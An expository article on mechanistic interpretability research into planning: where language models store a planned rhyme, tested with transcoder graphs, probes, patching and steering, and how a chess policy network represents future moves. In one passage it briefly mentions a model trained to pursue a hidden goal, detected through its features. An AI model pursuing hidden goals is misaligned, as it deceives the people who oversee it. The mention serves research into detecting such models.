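The researchers then run the model on a single prompt and describe its computation in terms of these features. Wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference back as an "error node", which can influence other nodes but has no interpretation. They also fix the attention weights at their values from this run. The effect of one feature on another is then linear, and the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

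$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

$a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and the residual stream. If the activation is 4 and the weight is 0.5, the source contributes 2 to the target's input. The target becomes active if its total input exceeds its threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. They then label the remaining features by hand and group those that play similar roles.

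The graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute may reach the same output in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore use each graph to form hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the model itself.

### From the sound of "it" to the last word

Tracing the couplet's graph back from the output "rabbit" leads to the newline. Features at "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et", which in turn activate the features for "rabbit" and "habit". The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab", which helps explain why both candidates rhyme with the whole phrase "grab it".

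The candidate features at the newline have positive edges to a different group of features at the last position before the rhyme. This second group, which the researchers label *say "rabbit"*, raises the score of the token "rabbit". So the graph represents "rabbit" as a possible ending only at the newline, and as an imminent output at the end of the line.

### Changing the plan

Lindsey and colleagues first changed features at the newline, kept the rest of the line the same, and measured the probability of the last word. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound, and injected features for other words and sounds. These changes strongly affected which word came last.

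The text was the same in every run, so the effect must have passed through hidden states. This rules out the simplest alternative, that the model infers the last word entirely from "His hunger was like a starving".

The researchers then let the model rewrite the whole second line, drawing 500 samples for each experiment. With "rabbit" suppressed, it wrote a line that ended in "habit". This suggests that the newline held at least two candidates, and that the model could use one when the other was suppressed. With "green" injected, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", although "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The word represented at the newline evidently guides the rest of the line even when it breaks the rhyme.

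To find out where the plan has its effect, the researchers steered the model at each position in turn. They subtracted the "rabbit" and "habit" features, added a "green" feature found in another poem, and measured the probability of the last word. The intervention changed this probability only at the newline, which makes the newline a planning site in the strict sense.

The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, it normally follows "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One line they count as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the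 word.

Claude would rarely end these lines in "rabbit" or "green" on its own, so 70% is a large effect. It shows that later positions usually respond to a word placed at the newline, but not that the model had put one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the features or the model had not planned a word.

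The carrot couplet is also a selected example. The researchers say their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases come from these successes. The couplet is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but we can't infer much from it about how often the model does so.

### How one position can govern a whole line

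The "rabbit" features don't have to stay active after the newline, because attention heads can fetch the plan from there later, for instance just before the model writes "like" and again before the last word.

Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph, for the word "like", to see whether the plan also shapes the words before the rhyme. In this graph, the same "rabbit" features at the newline promote a group of comparison features, which are usually active just before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a convenient way to reach "rabbit", since a carrot thief's hunger can easily resemble an animal's. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model produced a different transition that suited "habit".

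This makes the couplet a case of backward planning as well as forward planning. (In a newer Claude model, swapping a planned "fight" for "light" likewise changed a word before the rhyme, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports.)

The words already written also contain part of the plan. After "His hunger was like a starving", few endings other than an animal make sense, and this can be inferred from the text at the last position. So the hidden state at the newline has less left to determine as the line goes on. But changing that hidden state still affected the last word, even with the text fixed.

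The planned rhyme may appear at the newline rather than at "it", where the sound is first available, because the newline is the first position at which the line has definitely ended. At "it", the line could still continue with "quickly" or "at once", and the next line would then have to rhyme with a different sound. Lindsey and colleagues don't test this explanation. The token that follows the newline, "His", would suit many possible endings, so a specific rhyme seems to be of little use in predicting it. The planned rhyme therefore looks more like pre-caching than a breadcrumb, although only a change in training could establish that.

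Models also store information at delimiters in text other than verse. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for harmful requests often become active at the newlines after a user's message, and they cite work in which attention heads that determine sentiment read information stored at commas. In their pruned graphs, the final position often contains important features at all layers, while earlier positions contain them only at lower layers. We would expect this if a position fetches information from earlier ones fairly early in its computation and does the rest itself.

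### Is the plan absent from the rest of the line?

The "rabbit" features were inactive at later positions, which is some evidence that the representation did not persist across the second line in the same form and at similar strength. Lindsey and colleagues often find the same feature active at many neighbouring tokens, so their transcoder can detect a representation that persists. In another model, which had learned in training to pursue a hidden goal, they found features related to the goal active throughout every conversation.

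But the information could be present in a weaker or different form. JumpReLU sets a signal just below its threshold to zero, so a faint copy of the plan would look the same as no copy. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku is 21.7%, and the error nodes, which hold whatever it fails to reconstruct, could contain part of the plan. The transcoder also learns only to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, so it is unlikely to develop a feature for information that an attention head has copied into a column but no MLP there uses.

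A word also doesn't always correspond to a single feature. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Similarly, the model might represent "rabbit" in the middle of a line with different features from those it uses at the newline. The graphs would show the mid-line features only if they contributed enough to survive pruning.

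An edge from the newline to the end of the line can also hide intermediate steps. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all routes, so it includes any in which one head copies information from the newline to "hunger" and a head in a higher layer copies it from "hunger" to the last position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of such routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Each head also transforms what it copies, so the plan at "hunger" might lie along a direction that neither the "rabbit" feature nor the steering experiment would pick up.

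The steering experiment provides evidence beyond the features' inactivity, but subtracting "rabbit" at "hunger" is the weaker half. It would fail even if "hunger" held a copy, because the last position can still read "rabbit" from the intact newline. Adding "green" at "hunger" is more informative, because it shows that the last position doesn't simply pick up a planned word from wherever one appears.

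Even this result may depend on how the researchers intervened. In the procedure that Ameisen and colleagues describe, the attention weights stay at their values from the original run. If the position-by-position test did the same, adding "green" at "hunger" could affect the heads at the last position only as much as they already attended to "hunger". If the attention weights had been free to change, the added feature might have drawn more attention to that position.

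Freezing attention can greatly change how much effect an intervention has. On a different prompt, Kamath and colleagues altered what a set of heads attended to and measured the effect on the output. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads, probably because heads that aren't frozen can compensate.

The original graphs also leave out why a head attends to the newline in the first place. Kamath and colleagues address this kind of gap by breaking down a head's attention score. For a query position $q$ and a key position $k$, the score is

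$$h_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, h_k$$

If we write each hidden state as a sum of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In multiple-choice questions, researchers found heads that attend to the right option because a "correct answer" feature is active there. The same analysis of the couplet could show whether the heads' attention depends on features for a rhyme, a newline, or both.

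A more direct test would block attention from the last position to the newline and check whether the model still predicts "rabbit". If it did, either the positions in between held a copy of the plan or the text alone was enough. Without such a test, the evidence shows that the newline controls the rhyme and that one set of features is active only there, but not that the hidden states at "hunger" or "starving" contain nothing about the plan. A model can use information that a readout doesn't show, as *Verbalizable Representations* found in a different task. When a Claude model continued text with a fixed line width, the J-lens showed no character count, yet the model broke its lines in about the right places.

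### A second look with a different instrument

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later tested the newline without a transcoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a vector, and applied this method to the same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. The description of the newline's hidden state mentioned a rabbit several times. That alone is weak evidence, because the model that writes the description could have guessed the rhyme from other information in the hidden state.

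They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the hidden state at the newline. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled.

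They also replaced the newline's entire hidden state with the vector for the edited description. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, doing this at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan consistently produced "mouse". This confirms that the newline controls the rhyme in that model, but it provides little evidence about copies of the plan elsewhere, because any later position that attends to the newline would also have received the altered plan.

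In Opus 4.6, the same replacement had no effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have intervened at the wrong layer, the reconstructed vector may be too inaccurate, or the plan may be spread over several tokens. If the last explanation is right, Claude 3.5 Haiku's concentration of the plan at a single newline does not hold for all language models.

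## Do other language models store the rhyme ahead of time or look it up when they need it?

Most of the open-weight language models tested keep the rhyme at the last word of the first line and look it up there while writing the second. A few models from Google's Gemma family also pass it on to the newline, where Claude 3.5 Haiku holds its planned words. Because anyone can download these models, researchers could run the same tests on many of them, from under one billion to 70 billion parameters.

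### What probes find at the newline

Ma and Rui trained their probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the couplets, and the researchers cut the second lines short and let each model complete them. The probes had to predict the last word of each completion, which came an average of eight tokens after the newline.

Probes at the newline predict the rhyme word far more accurately than similar probes predict the eighth token ahead in ordinary text, where accuracy falls steadily with distance until the probes are no longer useful. So the models don't always carry this much information about distant words. But ordinary text rarely contains a clue as strong as a rhyme. Even if the newline holds only the sound of "fright", a probe can narrow the ending down to a small set of words, whether or not the model has chosen one.

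Within a couplet, accuracy is high at the rhyme word (the last word of the first line) and at the newline, then drops sharply at the next token, "and", even though that token is closer to the ending. This is a clear case of fading across positions. The word "and" starts a new column, and little information about the rhyme seems to reach it.

The drop is larger in larger models. Ma and Rui measured it as the largest gap at any layer between accuracy at the newline and accuracy at the next token. In Gemma-3, the drop rises from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it is statistically indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

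None of this shows that a model uses the rhyme information found at the newline. Ma and Rui point out that the newline may attend to the rhyme word and pick up its sound without any later position using it.

### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

The researchers tested which position matters with five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "doom" and "dread". They ran a model on the "doom" version, replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from the "dread" version, and counted how often the second line ended in a rhyme for "dread". In one successful case, the model wrote "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed". The new rhyme almost never appeared when they instead inserted a vector of zeros or a hidden state from an unrelated sentence.

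In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the rhyme word works well in the lower layers and loses most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the newline starts to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it redirects 63% of the lines. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, because causal influence shifts from the rhyme word to the newline.

The crossover depends on the layers in which attention heads copy the rhyme. Suppose that heads at the newline copy it from "doom" in layers 28 to 30. If we patch "doom" in layer 10, the heads haven't copied anything yet, so they copy the rhyme of "dread" instead. Patching "doom" in layer 40 is too late, because the newline already holds the old rhyme and later positions read it from there. A patch at the newline in layer 10 also fails, because the inserted hidden state doesn't contain the new rhyme yet and the heads later add the rhyme of "doom".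 By layer 33 the newline's hidden state contains the rhyme, so replacing it changes the line.

No other model they tested does this. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they replaced a position's hidden states at all layers at once.

| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 53% | 2% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 76% | 1% |
| **Llama-3 8B** | 79% | 0% |
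| **Llama-3 70B** | 75% | 2% |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 90% | 0% |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 85% | 67% |

(The two figures for Gemma-3-27B add up to more than 100% because replacing the rhyme word also changes what the newline copies from it.)

Probing and patching thus give different results about how this ability grows. In Gemma-3, the probe gap rises with every increase in size, while the effect of patching the newline is zero at 12 billion parameters and large at 27 billion. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also encode the rhyme at the newline, yet patching it almost never changes the line. Since the patch leaves the original rhyme word in place, the copy at the newline could still be a backup that these models would use if they could not read that word.

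### Tracing the handoff to five heads

Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention from the newline to the rhyme word and patched the top few together. Patching the three heads that attend almost only to the rhyme word, with attention weights of 0.95 to 0.99, had almost no effect. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected 46% of the lines.

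That test replaces each head's output with its output from the other prompt. A stricter version, two-stage path patching, isolates the route from the rhyme word through the heads:

1. Run the "doom" prompt with only the hidden state at "doom" replaced by the one from "dread", and record what each head writes at the newline.
2. Run the "doom" prompt again without that replacement, but make the selected heads write their recorded outputs at the newline.

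In the second run, the new rhyme can reach the rest of the line only through the selected heads. With the same five heads, 57% of the lines switched, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole hidden state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads, heads that attend to the comma, and the MLPs at the newline had no effect.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts. The 95% interval for the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs range from 40% to 90%. Adding more heads to the set also reduced the effect, to 32% with fifteen heads, and other rhymes may depend on other heads. The evidence for the handoff itself is stronger, because Ma and Rui found the same crossover when they repeated the experiment with steering, using ten rhyme sounds and 100 first lines for each. In that experiment, steering at the newline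 in layers 30 to 40 redirected 85% to 95% of the lines.

### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues had already found the same division by steering a larger set of models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, nearly all in both a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used 20 pairs of rhyme sounds, such as "-ing" and "-air". For each pair, they built a steering direction from 85 first lines per sound, then had the model complete 20 new first lines 50 times each. They measured forward planning by comparing how often the steered model produced the new rhyme with how often it normally rhymes.

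Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers, and in most models it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Steering there worked in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning did not create this use of the newline.

They also ran a blocking test on Gemma-3-27B, of a kind that is missing for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prevented later positions from attending to the rhyme word, the newline, or both. The model could still rhyme well with either one blocked, but not with both blocked. This answers the worry that the newline might influence the rhyme only when a researcher patches something in there, because the model still found the rhyme when the rhyme word was blocked and nothing had been inserted.

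But the model could also rhyme without the newline, so the handoff isn't exclusive. Attention weights always add up to one, so blocking one position leaves more weight for the other, and the model may then use a source it would otherwise mostly ignore. The test therefore shows that either position is sufficient, but not how much each contributes in normal use.

In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that bring the rhyme into the second line. They looked at points where steering changes the model's preferred wording. For example, after "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick / And stood for years, enduring", the model prefers "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it prefers "sun and rain". The researchers then left the model unsteered but gave these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering. In four couplets, this recovered 59% to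 93% of the shift in preference.

The two heads attend to both the rhyme word and the newline from every position in the second line, but they significantly affect the next word only at some positions, usually near the end. So even a model that stores the rhyme at the newline has to look it up from there. In this model, looking up the rhyme is also separate from acting on it, since the heads retrieve it throughout the line but the later layers don't use it most of the time.

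### A sound or a word?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's features at the newline represent particular words, such as "rabbit". Patching the Gemma models and steering them towards a rhyme sound can't show whether they also pick a particular word at the newline, because any word with the right sound counts as a success.

Maar and colleagues tried to distinguish representations of a specific word from representations of a rhyme sound, using "light" and "night", which rhyme with each other. They built a steering direction from first lines that strongly suggest one word or the other, and applied it at the newline after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They had only a handful of suitable first lines for building the direction, so the effect may be larger than they could measure.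 Still, the larger Gemma model seems to represent a specific word to some extent at the newline, while the smaller one seems to represent mostly a sound.

Features in the models support the second half of this claim. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers found a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night" and on the newline after a first line with that rhyme. It is not active on the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the newline, which fits the finding that steering at the newline fails in Llama models.

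This difference affects what we count as a plan. Storing the sound "-ight" means remembering a constraint from a word already in the text. Choosing "night" goes further, because it selects a future word from the many that satisfy that constraint.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" example comes from a task in which the model has to anticipate a particular word. The task has 458 descriptions like "Someone who handles financial records is", which Claude 4 Sonnet generated and the researchers checked by hand. About three quarters should be followed by "a" and the rest by "an".

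The Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always choose "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes choose "an" correctly, and Qwen3-14B does so in more than 80% of the cases that need it. The small models fail even when they can work out the answer. In a similar task that begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they continue with "are 1" because the number they compute doesn't influence the verb before it.

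When the models got "an" right, setting the features for "accountant" and other planned words to zero made "an" less likely. When they got it wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on "a", probably because the models produce "a" by default, without support from the planned word.

Alternatively, a feature for "accountant" might happen to raise the score of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers changed the same features but held all others fixed, so no intermediate feature could respond. The effect became much weaker. The planned word therefore affects the output partly through other features, such as those that promote "an".

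This is backward planning over the shortest possible distance. The features for "accountant" and "an" are both active at the word "is", so the model doesn't have to carry the plan to another position. Once it has written "an", it can work out "accountant" again from the text.

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect when they steered at the end of a question. In all 23 models, steering towards an answer that begins with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common. They also asked Gemma-3-27B, "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers put "is" into the text without steering, the model never answered "1", so the steered state must have carried something about the number itself.

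### How Qwen3 looks up a rhyme late

To study couplets, Hanna and Ameisen built feature graphs similar to those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using up to 100 successful couplets per model. Qwen3-14B rhymes about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page".

Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen3-14B writes "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The graph shows little sign of the rhyme at the start of the second line. Towards the end of the line, the model activates features that usually appear a few tokens before a line of verse ends. These features cause attention heads to attend to "stayed", where other features mark the end of a line. The heads copy the "-ayed" sound into the current position, and the sound remains active over the last few positions until the model writes "laid".

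Because the graphs hold attention fixed, Hanna and Ameisen tested separately what makes a head look back, using only couplets that the model had originally rhymed:

- When they strengthened the near-end features early in the line, models above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens early. Some produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- When they suppressed the near-end features, those models rhymed less than 20% of the time.
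- Suppressing the end-of-line features at the last word of the first line had a similarly large effect, although the lines stayed fluent.
- When they took the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line depended most on the near-end features, and made them attend to the start of the text instead, rhyming also fell, but by 20 to 30 percentage points less than when they suppressed the near-end features.

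The smaller effect in the last test suggests that other heads can also fetch the rhyme. Together, the tests are good evidence for late lookup. They show both what the heads copy and what triggers the lookup, while the published graphs of Claude's couplet don't show both.

Late lookup also fits the sharp drop in Ma and Rui's probe results after the newline. If the model doesn't need the rhyme to produce the first few words, copying it into their columns would serve no purpose. Probes would then fail to detect the rhyme for most of the line, even though the model could still look it up at "stayed".

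### Is that planning?

Hanna and Ameisen say that language models do plan the rhyme ahead. At the end of a couplet's first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme, strengthened those from a couplet with a different rhyme, and let the model continue. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if matching vowels count as a rhyme.

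The result shows that the rhyme features cause the later rhyme. But the researchers changed these features at the rhyme word, where the sound is part of the word the model has just read. A system that did no preparation would also write a different rhyme if someone changed the word it had to rhyme with. The experiment meets their definition of forward planning, but it gives much weaker evidence of preparation than a change at the newline would.

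If the models planned backward from the new rhyme, the words in between would lead up to it. In the larger models, steering changed these words more than random sampling did. To test whether the changes made the new rhyme more likely, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered line and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. Without steering, the model still completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models don't do much backward planning in couplets.

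Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion with a different test. They delete the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then ask the model to supply the missing word. If the second line was written towards an "-ick" rhyme, its remaining words should make "-ick" endings more likely even when the model can't see the first line. Every model supplies a word with the right sound more often than chance, which the researchers estimate from how often other rhyme sounds appear. When the line was written under steering, the models supply the new rhyme about as often as they supply the original rhyme for normal lines.

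Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. It is probably due mainly to the difference between their tests. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, the steering was still active or the original first line was still visible when the model produced the last word. Either one is a strong cue for a rhyme and could hide a small contribution from the words in between. The second test deletes the first line, which removes that cue and makes the test more sensitive. But it can also detect preparation that began only a few words earlier. For example, "rain" is a likely ending for anyone after "enduring the sun and", and the model may have settled on that phrase only three words before.

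Both sets of results would be consistent with a model that looks up the rhyme late and then chooses a few words to lead into it. Hanna and Ameisen found some direct evidence for this. In a small minority of Qwen3-14B's couplets, a feature that promotes "night" is active before the model writes "in the night". They also strengthened features of this kind while the model continued simple children's stories. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Even with Qwen3-14B, though, only about 10% of the steered texts contained the promoted word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

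### What counts as improvisation in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues describe Gemma-2-2B's ending "a crunchy habit" as improvised, because no feature passed their test, which required a feature to both promote "habit" and shape the words before it. The model predicted "habit" using two groups of features, one for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must".

By this test, a feature that stores a sound counts as a plan only if it also promotes the word "habit" and influences the rest of the line. The late lookup in Qwen3 would therefore mostly count as improvisation, even though Hanna and Ameisen classify it as forward planning. The two studies may well describe similar behaviour in different terms.

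The same model did meet the stricter standard on some programming problems. Nainani and colleagues could classify 24 of the 60 problems that the instruction-tuned version could solve, and found planning in 13 of those. So the lack of a plan in the couplet doesn't reflect a general inability to prepare for a later token. That result also comes from a single poem, which is weak evidence of how Gemma-2-2B writes verse.

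### Testing the newline in small models

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) later tested two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, on more poems. The experiment suppressed features for one rhyme and added a feature for a word with a different rhyme, one position at a time. The prompts stopped just before the rhyming word, and the change had a strong effect at a single position, the last one before the output. Jacopin at first reported that both models had a planning site like Claude 3.5 Haiku's, but has since corrected the claim to say that they share Haiku's sharp peak but not its location.

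*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a follow-up covering four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, explains why the peak is weak evidence of planning. Randomly chosen features also had their greatest effect at the last position, although a much smaller one, because anything added there directly affects the next word. When Jacopin added a rhyme feature at the newline and let the model write the whole line, the injected word usually became the *first* word of that line (in 703 of 720 samples of one experiment), and the rhyme stayed the same. The chosen features make a model produce a word immediately rather than hold it for later.

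This could still be a failure of the method, because Jacopin selected features by the words they promote and might have missed features for a planned word. The last experiment avoids that problem by replacing the newline's hidden states at every layer with those from a poem that calls for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The newline in these small models evidently has little or no influence on the rhyme, whatever features it contains.

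Negative results from steering deserve more caution, since a method may fail because of where or how a researcher applies it. Jacopin's earlier paper reports that six methods without transcoders, including steering and patching, failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma-2-2B. But Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested by intervening at the rhyme word.

The earlier paper also has a small example of a rhyme that fades across layers. With the logit lens, rhyming words appear from layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B and remain visible through to the output. In Llama-3.2-1B, they appear in layers 11 to 14 but are gone at layer 15, the last one, and the model rhymes unreliably. If rhyming words disappeared from the readout at an earlier layer, that could mean the information had changed form. But at the last layer the lens gives the model's actual prediction, so other words do outrank the rhyme in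 Llama by the end. Jacopin suggests that a model may need more than 16 layers to keep its choice, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't establish a threshold.

### Three strategies

The studies suggest three ways to get from the first line to the rhyme.

| Strategy | Where a change redirects the rhyme | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose words at the line break** | Newline | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
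| **Hand the rhyme over in mid-network** | Rhyme word in lower layers, newline in higher ones | Gemma-3-27B, probably Gemma-2-9B |
| **Look the rhyme up late** | Rhyme word | Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters |

In Qwen3-32B, the Llama-3 models and the smaller Gemma-3 models, as in the last group, patching the newline has almost no effect. But patching shows where a model reads the rhyme, not when. Hanna and Ameisen traced the timing in the smaller Qwen3 models, but nobody has done so for these models.

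The first two strategies may also be similar. Claude's "rabbit" features get their input from the sound of "it" in the first line, so information about that sound must reach the newline in Claude too. Claude may transfer it in the same way, then also use it to choose words. To check this, researchers would have to patch the rhyme word in Claude layer by layer, as Ma and Rui did in Gemma.

Models differ in where they store the rhyme, and the methods largely agree on these differences. Patching and steering both show a difference between Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. Replacing the newline's whole hidden state often changes the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but has almost no effect in the small models that Jacopin tested. The choice of method matters more for the dispute about backward planning and for whether a late lookup counts as a plan.

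Size can't be the only reason the models differ, since Gemma-2-9B uses the newline and Llama-3.1-70B, with almost eight times as many parameters, does not. The way the models split text into tokens doesn't seem to explain the difference either. In Ma and Rui's couplets, Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat the comma and the line break as one token, while Gemma-3 gives the newline its own token. But the smaller Gemma-3 models split the text in the same way and don't use the newline. Maar and colleagues also found the same division between models when they used first lines that, in their published examples, don't end in a comma. The remaining differences are in architecture and training, and Ma and Rui leave open which of them produces the handoff.

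## What does a chess network represent about moves still to come?

A language model can choose a rhyme late in the line, because the first few words rarely depend on it. In chess, whether a move is good can depend entirely on the moves that follow. Giving up a knight is a blunder unless the follow-up works, so a network needs information about the follow-up when it judges the sacrifice.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for information about future moves in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. The engine normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out many continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which takes in a board and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass.

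### From board to move in one pass

The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and 24 attention heads per layer. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a sequence position, with a hidden state of 768 numbers at every layer. Every square can attend to every other, unlike the tokens in a language model.

To score a move from a source square $s$ to a target square $t$, the network combines the final hidden states of those two squares:

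$$\text{score}(s \to t) = f(h_{L,s})^{\top}\, g(h_{L,t})$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are small networks, and the final softmax covers only the legal moves. The score depends on nothing else, so by the last layer, whatever the network has computed about a move must be in the hidden states of its source and target squares.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe this family of networks and argue that the design makes it easy to attribute hidden states and attention to particular squares. Some other chess transformers take a game as a list of moves, so it is less obvious where they would represent a rook that might later move to h4.

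The network plays well even without search. A bot that uses only a slightly smaller version of it has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the full engine plays games against itself, and the policy network learns to predict how often the search visited each move. Training therefore rewards the network for matching in one pass the move preferences that the search reached by trying continuations. Representing the follow-up helps the network produce its current output, so pre-caching isn't needed to explain the representation.

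After each move, Leela processes the new board as a separate input, with no hidden states carried over from the previous move. (Recurrent networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban do carry them over.) If Leela represents a later rook move while choosing a knight move, that representation can influence only the choice of the knight move and can't later cause the rook move. Look-ahead in Leela thus resembles the half of backward planning in which a later step shapes an earlier one.

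This kind of look-ahead is easier to locate than a plan in text. A language model could store a planned rhyme at any of several positions, and many words would fit, so researchers have to guess where to look and what to look for. A chess move involves specific squares, and in a puzzle with one winning line we know which moves should come next. The final move scores depend only on source and target squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

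Each square also has a role in the current position, so changing its hidden state could affect the output for reasons unrelated to a future move. The square's location alone therefore doesn't show that the network represents one, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the choice of test positions.

### Puzzles that rules of thumb don't solve

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line for both sides. They count every turn as a move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They kept puzzles with a line of at least three moves that met these conditions:

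- A much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%. This removes puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve.
- Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50%. If it can't solve a puzzle, there is no reason to expect the correct line in its hidden states.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. Otherwise the third move would depend on an uncertain reply, and no probe could predict it well.

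About 22,500 puzzles remained. (Sandmann and colleagues, who reuse the procedure, give the cut-offs for the weak network as 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply.)

Activation patching also requires an altered version of each board. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's probability for that move. It then selected the one that least changed the weak network's probabilities across all moves.

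For example, adding an enemy pawn that guards the knight's landing square would be a poor choice, because the pawn would change even the weak network's output. The selected changes spoil the winning move for subtler reasons. Patching then shows where Leela holds information that the weak network doesn't use. This information probably includes look-ahead, but the selection doesn't rule out other information.

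### From h6 to h4 to g6

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The altered board differs at h6, which is on the same file as h4, so a piece there would probably block the rook's check.

The researchers patched one square at one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the winning move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell.

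In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect, as expected, since the inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, the largest effect comes from patching h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers, it comes from patching g6, the target of the knight move the network must score. The difference at h6 evidently changes what the network represents at h4, which affects its score for the knight move.

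The same sequence appears on average across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the altered square. Patching that square lowers the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it uses the largest of about 61 effects in each puzzle.

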